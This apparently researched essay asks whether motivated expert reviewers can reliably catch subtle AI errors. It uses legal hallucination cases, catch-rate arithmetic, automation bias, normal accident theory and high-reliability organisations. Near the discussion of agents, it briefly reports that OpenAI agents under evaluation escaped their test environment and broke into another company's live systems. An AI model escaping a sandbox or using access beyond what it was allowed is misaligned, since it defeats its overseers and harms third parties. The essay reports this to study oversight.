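# Can expert teams with strong incentives reliably catch subtle AI errors?

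## What it means to catch a subtle AI error

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, write fluent prose and code, and lawyers, doctors and programmers now use them at work. The models make mistakes. When clients or judges worry about that, firms and AI developers tend to answer that a skilled person with a lot to lose reviews the output before anyone relies on it. A lawyer can lose a licence over a false filing, and a hospital can be sued. Firms and developers expect people with that much at stake to check.

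Courts have started to require this assurance. In November 2026, the federal appeals court in Denver announced that everyone who files there must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). From January, the court can strike a document that breaks the rule, dismiss an appeal or impose fines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires anyone who drafts with AI to certify that a person reviewed the AI's language for accuracy. A signed certification doesn't show how closely that person checked.

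Hardly anyone denies that experts can find AI errors, but a client needs to know how often they do, and whether that rate holds up over many documents. A lawyer who reads a cited case will usually notice if it concerns something else. The rate is harder to predict for the four-hundredth brief, when the previous 399 looked fine. Reviewers also can't save their attention for the difficult passages, because leading AI systems do well on some hard tasks and fail on easier ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these capabilities "jagged". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviewed cases from cars, airliners and missile defence and concluded that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors". That is true of every safeguard, so a client still can't learn from it how many errors reviewers will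 miss.

### The terms

A *subtle error* is a mistake in output that looks right on a normal reading and shows only when someone checks it against a source, a test or independent work. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that states a thirty-day time limit for an appeal and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule does set a thirty-day limit, but the answer is too broad because parties get sixty days when the federal government is on one side, and a criminal defendant gets only fourteen. A software example is a date function that looks correct and works on every day except 29 February.

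A *hallucination* is content that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. The best-known example is "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision that ChatGPT invented and lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. The judge attached the fake opinion to his sanctions order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main commercial legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added its full text, with links, and took a few days to remove it. Some writers also use the word for any legal claim that its source does not support, but it is more useful to keep it for invented content, because invented and misread content need different checks.

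The *catch rate* is the share of errors in a piece of work that checkers find before anyone uses it. If an AI-drafted hospital discharge summary has ten errors and the doctor finds nine, the catch rate is 90%. Hardly anyone knows this number outside an experiment, because nobody knows how many errors the work contained. As UNC Law Library points out, the public record of bad court filings covers only cases where someone got caught and a court reported it. Researchers measure the catch rate by planting errors in clean documents and counting how many a checker finds.

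An *escaped error* is one still in the work when someone files, publishes, runs or acts on it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found at least one non-existent reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references across the sciences and conservatively estimated that nearly 147,000 references from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these.

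*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It predates chatbots. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, and people kept trusting the software despite substantial evidence against it.

The bias produces two kinds of error. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a small tumour that the software did not mark. A *commission error* means following wrong automated advice despite available evidence that contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the dose on the screen while the patient's chart shows failing kidneys. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief risks a commission error if she accepts a citation that her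 own research contradicts, and an omission error if she does not notice an argument that the draft left out.

### Errors nobody checked, and errors that survive a check

The *Mata* filing contained ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings.

Anyone could have found the fabricated cases in minutes. Hicks explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools that match citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flag the ones they cannot find. A fake citation gets through because nobody looked it up, and fear of punishment doesn't always make people check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer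 who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised it would not happen again, and then cited more of them. An AI reporter lost his job this year over invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Two anecdotes prove little about teams, but they are evidence against the idea that knowing the danger is enough.

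When a filing misrepresents a real case, looking up the citation only confirms that the case exists. Only someone who reads the opinion with the claim in mind will see that the two don't match. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a real filing, which cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly and then quotes a line from it about a "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The opinion contains no such line, but the sentiment fits the general drift of the *Zubulake* decisions, which makes the error easy to miss.

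Even a lawyer who has been told that a brief contains AI errors can fail to correct them all. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. The defendants, who had every reason to read the cases, noticed that too. A motivated reader with some time can catch errors like these, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch the ones Hicks mentions, where AI-written briefs concede points the client had no need to give up or drop strong arguments from earlier filings.

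Verma tested how well AI models catch obvious and subtle citation errors. The experiment altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, for instance by substituting an unrelated case or by changing only the page number to point elsewhere in the same opinion. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They flagged 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. They missed wrong pages mostly because they accepted text on the right topic as support. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do better. The evidence on human checkers is limited to three legal analysts, who judged 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the expected answer 84 to 88% of the time. Some of their disagreement may reflect errors in the answer key, since a wrong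 page can happen to support the claim.

A checker can also catch more errors by raising more false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from legal briefs and gave the model GPT-5 search tools to find them. It found 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were right. Anyone working from that list would chase roughly three false alarms for every two real errors, and would probably learn to ignore it.

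Public counts are a better guide to fake cases than to misstated ones. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly figures so far support him over Liu and colleagues, who in June described a steadily growing problem. But a misstated case enters the count only if an opponent or a judge reads the cited case, so the fall is weaker evidence about misstatements. The counts are also of little use for judging expert teams, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Still, more than 800 involve lawyers, and AI errors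 have turned up even in a filing from Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, 2% of citations in AI drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that a given citation is both wrong and missed is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. The chance that a brief has no missed errors is 0.998^40, or about 92.3%, so about 7.7% of briefs go out with at least one. If reviewers catch 99% of the wrong citations, that share drops to about 0.8%. In general, with error rate *p*, catch rate *c* and *n* citations, the share of briefs with a missed error is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

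Now let a firm file 500 such briefs a year, which makes 20,000 citations.

| Catch rate | Briefs with at least one escaped error | Expected escaped errors in a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 55% | 400 | effectively zero |
| 90% | 7.7% | 40 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 0.8% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.4 | 67% |

Reviewers who catch 99% of errors are doing very well, but their firm will still almost certainly miss at least one this year. Longer briefs raise the risk, just as higher volume does. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. On the same assumptions, a brief with 1,000 citations has an 86% chance of containing a missed error if reviewers catch 90% of errors, and an 18% chance if they catch 99%.

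The 2% figure is realistic and may be low. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked every case citation. The share that pointed to no real case, or gave one case's name with another's reference, was 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If reviewers catch 90% of these errors, at least one would escape in 4.8% of 40-citation briefs at the lower rate and 23% at the higher rate. These figures exclude real cases cited for things they do not say. Tools that search a legal database before answering can still make errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial tools of this type hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, and an October 2026 court case in which a filer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI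 tool without confirming them.

The formula treats errors as independent, but real errors cluster, as the eighteen in *Mata* did. Clustering puts the same number of escaped errors into fewer briefs, so the 7.7% would be too high, while the estimate of 40 escaped errors a year would stand. More importantly, the formula uses one catch rate for all errors, though reviewers may catch some kinds far more often than others. Suppose half of the wrong citations are fakes, of which reviewers catch 99%, and half are misstatements, of which they catch 50%. Then 18.5% of briefs would go out with an error, and a perfect lookup tool for fakes would reduce that only to 18.2%.

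Whether a given catch rate counts as reliable therefore depends on how much work is reviewed and how much harm a missed error does. The sanction in *Mata* was $5,000. If every missed error cost that much, a firm's expected loss would be $400 a brief with reviewers who catch 90% of errors, and $40 with reviewers who catch 99%. Careful reading also costs money. Checking 40 cited cases at fifteen minutes each takes ten hours, and Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved. On those numbers, a firm might reasonably accept 90%. That rate is too low if one missed error can lose the client's appeal, as the Denver court's rule now allows, or if a hospital is checking drug doses. Zero errors is the wrong benchmark in any case, since people made citation errors before AI did. The checker that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten human typos in briefs that predate language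 models.

### What the dispute turns on

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the catch rate, and especially about whether it lasts as reviewing becomes routine. A reviewer who has passed three hundred clean drafts may check the next one less carefully, or may have become faster and better at the job. Mandatory checks raise a related doubt, because reviewers can certify a draft without checking it.

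The standard assurance assumes that people look harder when their licences and reputations are at stake, which experiments on automation bias can test. A second checker adds very little if both checkers miss the same subtle errors, but if each catches 90% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. The hardest disagreement may be over work near the limit of the checkers' own skill, where a reader with plenty of time and strong incentives might still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

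## Normal accident theory and the case that some errors will always get through

The best-known argument that skilled, careful people cannot catch everything comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will fail now and then however good their operators are. If AI-assisted work is a system of that kind, a firm can't make it safe by hiring better reviewers or imposing bigger penalties.

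### Three Mile Island

The reactor had a relief valve that opened to let off pressure and was then supposed to close. On 28 March 1979 it stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The control panel showed the valve as closed because the indicator recorded only the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They could see the water level rising in the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and feared that it would fill up and damage the plant. So they cut back the pumps supplying emergency cooling water, and over half the core melted.

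In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced readings that nobody in the control room could understand, and so many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the core to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

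The presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called most mistakes of this kind "retrospective errors", because a reasonable decision becomes an error only once people know the outcome. There had been a warning in September 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there cut back the same pumps. They avoided serious harm because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, wrote a memo about the danger. The memo moved between departments for months, until someone asked about it at a water cooler and got an ambiguous "no problem".

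This looks less like negligence given that utilities were also sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and nothing marked this memo as more important than the rest. Even a prompt warning might not have helped, since operators had to decide about the pumps before they could know which kind of accident they were in. After the meltdown, Babcock & Wilcox sent new instructions to every plant with this equipment. These proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and the revised version was closer to the instructions used before the meltdown.

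### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow explained accidents like this with two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* is how much the parts can affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an early one is complex, because a fault in the late stage can disrupt the early one. An assembly line is linear, so a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. *Tight coupling* is the degree to which steps follow one another without time or slack to notice and correct a fault.

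Complexity and tight coupling don't always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. If it fails, nobody can stop the flood, but engineers can understand what broke. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a bad decision and someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class. Nuclear plants are both highly complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design or run is perfect, so small failures always occur. Designers add alarms and backups for the failures they can foresee. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way nobody foresaw, and operators will then act as they were trained to, which may make things worse. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a *normal accident* because it follows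 from the structure of the system and nobody can fully prevent it, though it may be very rare.

Perrow thought better management couldn't solve this, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. People need to follow fixed procedures set from the top when there is no time to spare, but the people at the controls need freedom to work out what is going on when interactions are unexpected. He saw no clear way to have both, short of an expensive redesign. Incentives don't solve it either, since in the purest normal accident nobody has done anything seriously wrong.

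The theory is hard to test because Perrow placed industries on his chart largely by judgement, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed in a confusing way. He uses the label "normal accident" sparingly. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were all avoidable and not true normal accidents. That makes the claim more precise, but it also leaves few famous disasters to support it. He cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. He also accepts that people can make a system less prone to normal accidents, as air traffic controllers did with separation rules and narrow routes. High-reliability theorists, who study organisations with very few serious failures, think good organisation can do much more to prevent accidents than Perrow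 allows. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is also more hopeful than he is.

### The nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons operations. These operations were a hard test for Perrow's pessimistic theory because the people who ran them were professional and disciplined, and knew how serious a mistake could be. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan quotes his opponent Kenneth Waltz, who argued that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because "they have every incentive to do so". Firms make much the same argument about the experts who check their AI output.

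Sagan answered with a record of near misses, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Late on 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin had faulty wiring, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. They knew there would be no drills at that alert level, so they thought the war had started. As Sagan told Racket in *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, a commander phoned Duluth and then drove onto the runway to stop them.

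That same week, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a California base. It then launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody had considered how this might look to Soviet observers who knew about the warheads. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the Tampa area. A test tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Commanders learned the alarm was false only after no explosion followed.

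The sabotage alarm and the test tape both existed to make the country safer. Sagan's clearest example of a safeguard that created a new danger comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had an early-warning radar. If the radar link went dead, commanders needed to know whether the equipment had failed or the Soviets had attacked. They first had sensors that would signal a nuclear blast. The Strategic Air Command then added a bomber that circled overhead and could report by radio.

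The bomber carried nuclear weapons. According to a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan where accounts differ, a fire broke out on board in January 1968 and the crew bailed out. The empty plane flew over the base and crashed seven miles offshore, setting off the conventional explosives in its bombs. There was no nuclear explosion, but the weapons' design could not rule one out. A nuclear blast there would have set off the sensors and cut both radio links, just as commanders expected a Soviet attack to do.

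The military learned little from the 1962 incidents. Sagan reports that officers at a base in Montana had rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authorisation. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that senior commanders wouldn't find out. The commands did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents. Sagan blames organisational politics. Senior officers find it easier to punish an operator than to change a procedure, and punishing the operator clears them of responsibility. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report mistakes. In November 1979, seventeen years after the New Jersey alarm, another exercise tape on a live system showed four command centres a full-scale Soviet attack. The military built a separate facility for running test tapes only after that.

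None of these incidents led to a nuclear war, so an optimist could count each one as an error that somebody caught. Sagan concluded that the organisations had done better than anyone should have expected. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the problems were "not the product of incompetent organizations" and reflected limits on how safe any organisation can be. The near misses are good evidence that single safeguards fail often, even with very strong incentives, but weaker evidence of how close the whole system came to disaster, because nobody knows how many of the remaining safeguards would have held. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list gives an example in which each of 20 mishaps had a 1% chance of ending in war, which leaves an 82% chance of surviving them all. The 1% is a guess, but by the same calculation, a 99% catch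 rate makes at least one escaped error almost certain over a year of briefs.

### Extra checks that backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A single fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. People may also do less when they know others are on duty, or take more risks because they feel protected.

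The early-warning network suffered a common-mode error in November 1961. All communication lines between the Strategic Air Command's headquarters and the air defence command went dead, and bomber crews across the country started their engines. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

In August 2007, an Air Force crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. The plane stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that no one double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would. A partner who signs an AI-drafted brief because an associate has "been through it" is also relying on someone else's check,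 and the associate may have read less carefully because the partner would see it next.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that extra guards could backfire under certain assumptions, but neither it nor Sagan's examples can show how often they do in real organisations.

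### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different way for errors to get past competent people. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather because the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters might fail. Their managers and NASA went ahead anyway.

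Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how schedule pressure gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan found that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and she rejected the view that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule because nothing bad has come of them so far.

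Perrow and Vaughan therefore give different reasons to doubt expert checkers. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not have understood their instruments in time. Before the *Challenger* launch, some engineers understood the danger well enough to warn about it, and a delay would have saved the crew. Vaughan's account doesn't depend on a complex or fast-moving system, so it applies more easily to people who review documents.

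### Applying the theories to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) had already used normal accident theory and high-reliability theory to assess the risks of AI applications in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI. They draw on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to identify four causes of drift: pressure to ship, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. They argue that all four exist at the leading AI companies, which largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

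Barkett and colleagues don't measure drift at any AI company. They picked these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that "consistency is not proof". A company that keeps revising its safety policy may be drifting or learning. They propose comparing successive versions of these policies to see whether the revisions follow new safety findings or moves by competitors. That would be a real test, but they leave it for future work.

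In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from past disasters. In one, they argue that assigning people to catch a machine's mistakes generally doesn't work, because people who aren't actively in control become complacent. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. They also describe a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's bad drug recommendation. Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

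These examples are a fair warning about who gets blamed, but weaker evidence of how many errors a reviewer will catch. The Uber driver had only seconds to react, while a lawyer can stop reading and look up the case. Kroll and colleagues give no catch rate for either.

They also disagree with Perrow, arguing that the risks behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. Perrow answers that investigators can always find an ignored warning after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same warnings and no accident. His objection applies to Barkett and colleagues too. Someone who starts from disasters will find rushed schedules and unread memos, but plenty of organisations have those and never have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every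 industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. Drift therefore looks common, but if nearly every organisation drifts, a client can't identify the dangerous ones from drift alone.

### Where AI-assisted work falls on Perrow's axes

Perrow's criteria give very different results for a lawyer reviewing an AI draft and for an AI agent, which carries out tasks itself, such as running code or making payments.

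| Perrow's criterion | AI-drafted brief, reviewed before filing | Agent that acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to delay a step | Hours or days, until the deadline | None, unless someone built in a pause |
| Ways to undo a mistake | Correct the draft, or file a corrected brief | Few, if the agent has sent money or deleted data |
| Effect of one fault on other parts | Usually small, since most citations stand alone | Can be large, since each action shapes the next |
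| What the checker can see | The cited source itself | Often only a log or the agent's own summary |

The brief falls near the loosely coupled, linear corner of Perrow's chart. An invented citation that gets through is what he calls a component failure accident: one part was bad, and somebody could have found it by looking. Firms that file enough briefs will still almost certainly miss some errors because of the volume. Better checking still helps, since raising a firm's catch rate from 90% to 99% cuts its missed errors by a factor of ten. Perrow doesn't think operators can get that kind of return from more effort when the danger lies in unforeseen combinations of failures.

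Other professions have less time to check for errors. A summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that many healthcare organisations are complex in his sense, but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. A doctor can leave an AI-drafted letter until the afternoon, but can't delay a dose that a patient in intensive care needs now.

Agents that act without approval are closer to nuclear plants on Perrow's chart. An agent may change a file that another program depends on, and that program may act on the change before anyone reads the log. A log entry that marks a backup as complete may show only that the agent gave the command, much as the panel at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. Faults can also spread quickly through ordinary software. Kroll and colleagues describe a badly formatted update to a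 popular security tool that stopped a large share of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. In Perrow's terms, that looks more like a dam failure than a meltdown, because one identifiable fault spread through a tightly coupled network.

An incident in July 2026 looks more like the accidents Perrow described. Barkett and colleagues report that OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and then broke into live systems at another company, Hugging Face. They mention the incident only briefly and don't say how long anyone had to intervene, so their account is weak evidence about coupling. Still, a reviewer who reads an agent's output only at the end of the day can't prevent harm the agent did earlier that day.

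Developers can make agents less tightly coupled by requiring approval before any irreversible step or by letting the agent work on a copy of the data. Perrow recommends this kind of decoupling for dangerous industries and accepts that it makes them less efficient. It would make agents slower, and speed is a large part of why firms use them.

### What holds without tight coupling

Several of the pessimists' arguments apply even without tight coupling. Perrow says that production pressure causes more small failures in systems of every kind. A firm that buys an AI tool to save hours will also be tempted to spend less time checking its output. That pressure can also remove the slack that makes reviewing a draft relatively safe. For example, review becomes tightly coupled when a brief reaches the reviewer forty minutes before the deadline, even if the firm's written policy calls for more time.

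Drift may be harder to notice in a law firm than it was at NASA. Suppose a lawyer stops reading every cited case because the last fifty were fine. If the fifty-first is wrong and neither the opponent nor the judge reads it, nothing happens, and the shortcut looks safer than before. NASA's engineers could measure the damage to the O-rings. The firm gets no such evidence unless it checks a sample of its old filings.

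Sagan's point about blame creates a problem for relying on strong incentives. The penalty that makes an associate check more carefully before filing also gives her a reason to keep quiet if she finds a mistake afterwards. If the firm fires whoever gets caught, it may never learn what kind of error its reviewers tend to miss.

One drawback of loose coupling, Perrow wrote, is that it "muffles warnings", because separate organisations don't pass on what they learn. The Davis-Besse memo, for example, never reached Three Mile Island. Law firms are also separate, and they compete. A firm that discovers that a popular drafting tool regularly misstates a certain type of ruling can change its own checks without telling anyone, while every other firm that uses the tool goes on filing the same mistake.

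## High-reliability theory and the case that disciplined organisations can catch them

A *high-reliability organisation* runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious failures. A firm that expects its experts to catch nearly every AI error is hoping to become one. High-reliability theory grew out of work in the 1980s by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that, by Perrow's reasoning, should have had regular disasters but had very few. They started with American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power grid, and their circle later added nuclear plants. On the carriers, they noticed that sailors moved to a new ship every few years and passed on warnings by telling stories of what had gone wrong on the last one.

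### What the researchers saw

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes several voyages on two aircraft carriers, where most management theory would predict disorder. Planes take off and land on a short, moving deck among live bombs and running engines, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Nearly the whole crew changes every forty months, and half the officers leave each year.

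An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever sees the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop all flights if he sees danger, without asking anyone. His superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him publicly if he was right. Officers settle the next day's flight plan mostly by arguing, and a senior officer gives a direct order only when they can't agree.

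The crew also watch one another. Almost everyone involved in a landing talks or listens on several channels at once, and experienced sailors react within moments to anything that doesn't fit the routine. Because of constant turnover, nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues think this helps, because people in stable, repetitive jobs grow complacent. The training takes time, though. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

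Air traffic controllers get good results in almost the opposite way. They stay in their jobs for years, and fixed rules, such as keeping planes five miles apart, give them a wide margin for error. So the theory doesn't offer a single method that a law firm could copy.

### Setting the arresting gear

A jet landing on a carrier lowers a hook, which catches a cable stretched across the deck. Four engines below deck control the resistance, and the crew must set each one for the incoming plane's speed and weight. If they set an engine for too heavy a plane, the cable can pull the hook out, while too light a setting can let the jet roll off the end of the deck.

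Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, so one team's mistake doesn't affect the others. People in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen more may be listening. All four teams can go wrong together only if the control tower gives them the wrong information, so the Navy has extra cross-checks there.

By April 1987, the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings. Its records showed no wrong setting that had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million settings. A law firm that gets 2% of its citations wrong and catches 90% of those errors would let through 2,000 errors per million citations. At the carriers' rate, a firm that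 files 20,000 citations a year would expect to miss one error every fifty years.

This is the best number the optimists have, but it isn't a catch rate. Crews didn't have to report wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many there were. The *Enterprise*'s record could therefore reflect superb checkers, or very good setters and ordinary checkers. If the teams first set one engine in a thousand dangerously wrong, the checkers would have had to catch 99.9% of those errors to bring the rate down to one in a million. If the teams made only one such error in 100,000 settings, catching 90% would have been enough.

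The watchers also had an advantage that people reviewing AI output lack. They were listening for anything unexpected, and a wrong setting sounds wrong to someone who knows what that type of plane needs. Subtle AI errors sound plausible, so a dozen lawyers listening for something odd might all have missed the invented *Zubulake* quotation.

### Five habits, and what they would ask of an AI review team

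Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew on this research in a 1999 paper to explain how people in such organisations stop small errors from growing. They named five habits, which together they called mindfulness. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, they believed mindfulness could counter the dangers Perrow described, because people who understand a system better can interrupt it in time.

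The first habit is *preoccupation with failure*. People treat every lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and they study near misses. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, adds that they take a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. A team that reviews AI drafts would have to record the errors it catches as well as the ones it misses. It would also need to plant errors in some drafts, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a month without catches meant that the drafts were clean or that the reviewers were tired.

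People have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes for this to work. The Field Guide describes an engineer who was given champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, even though his report led to every aircraft on the ship being grounded. A law firm would have to thank the associate who admits, an hour before filing, that she never read the eleventh case. The firm also couldn't judge teams by how few errors they report. The 1999 paper cites research by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led nursing units reported more errors because nurses there felt free to speak. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents.

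*Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting neat labels and summaries. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) illustrates it with a fire that got out of control in New Mexico in May 2000. A crew planned to burn 300 acres to clear fuel. The man in charge rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale he had found online, which used the values 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 3 and 5. He followed the scale as posted, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the mistake in it. His total made a hard burn look fairly easy, so he planned for too few people. The fire spread to 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

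That was a subtle error in the strict sense, since the rating looked fine to anyone who didn't compare the scale with the official one. In a law firm, the equivalent simplification is the note "citations verified", which could mean that someone read forty opinions or that a program confirmed that forty cases exist. A careful team would record which check was done.

The third habit, *sensitivity to operations*, means that some people always know what is happening, even when it differs from the plan. In an AI review team, somebody would have to know which model the drafting tool is running this week and how long reviewers really spend on a brief. Models can get worse at a particular task, as ChatGPT's models did at case citations in the tests by Liu and colleagues. A reviewer who had learned how much to trust the older model would have trusted the newer one too much.

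Weick and Sutcliffe say the first three habits help people anticipate trouble and the other two help them contain it. *Commitment to resilience* means practising for surprises. A review team with this habit would expect to miss some errors and would rehearse what to do after missing one, such as correcting the filing, telling the client and searching other briefs for the same error.

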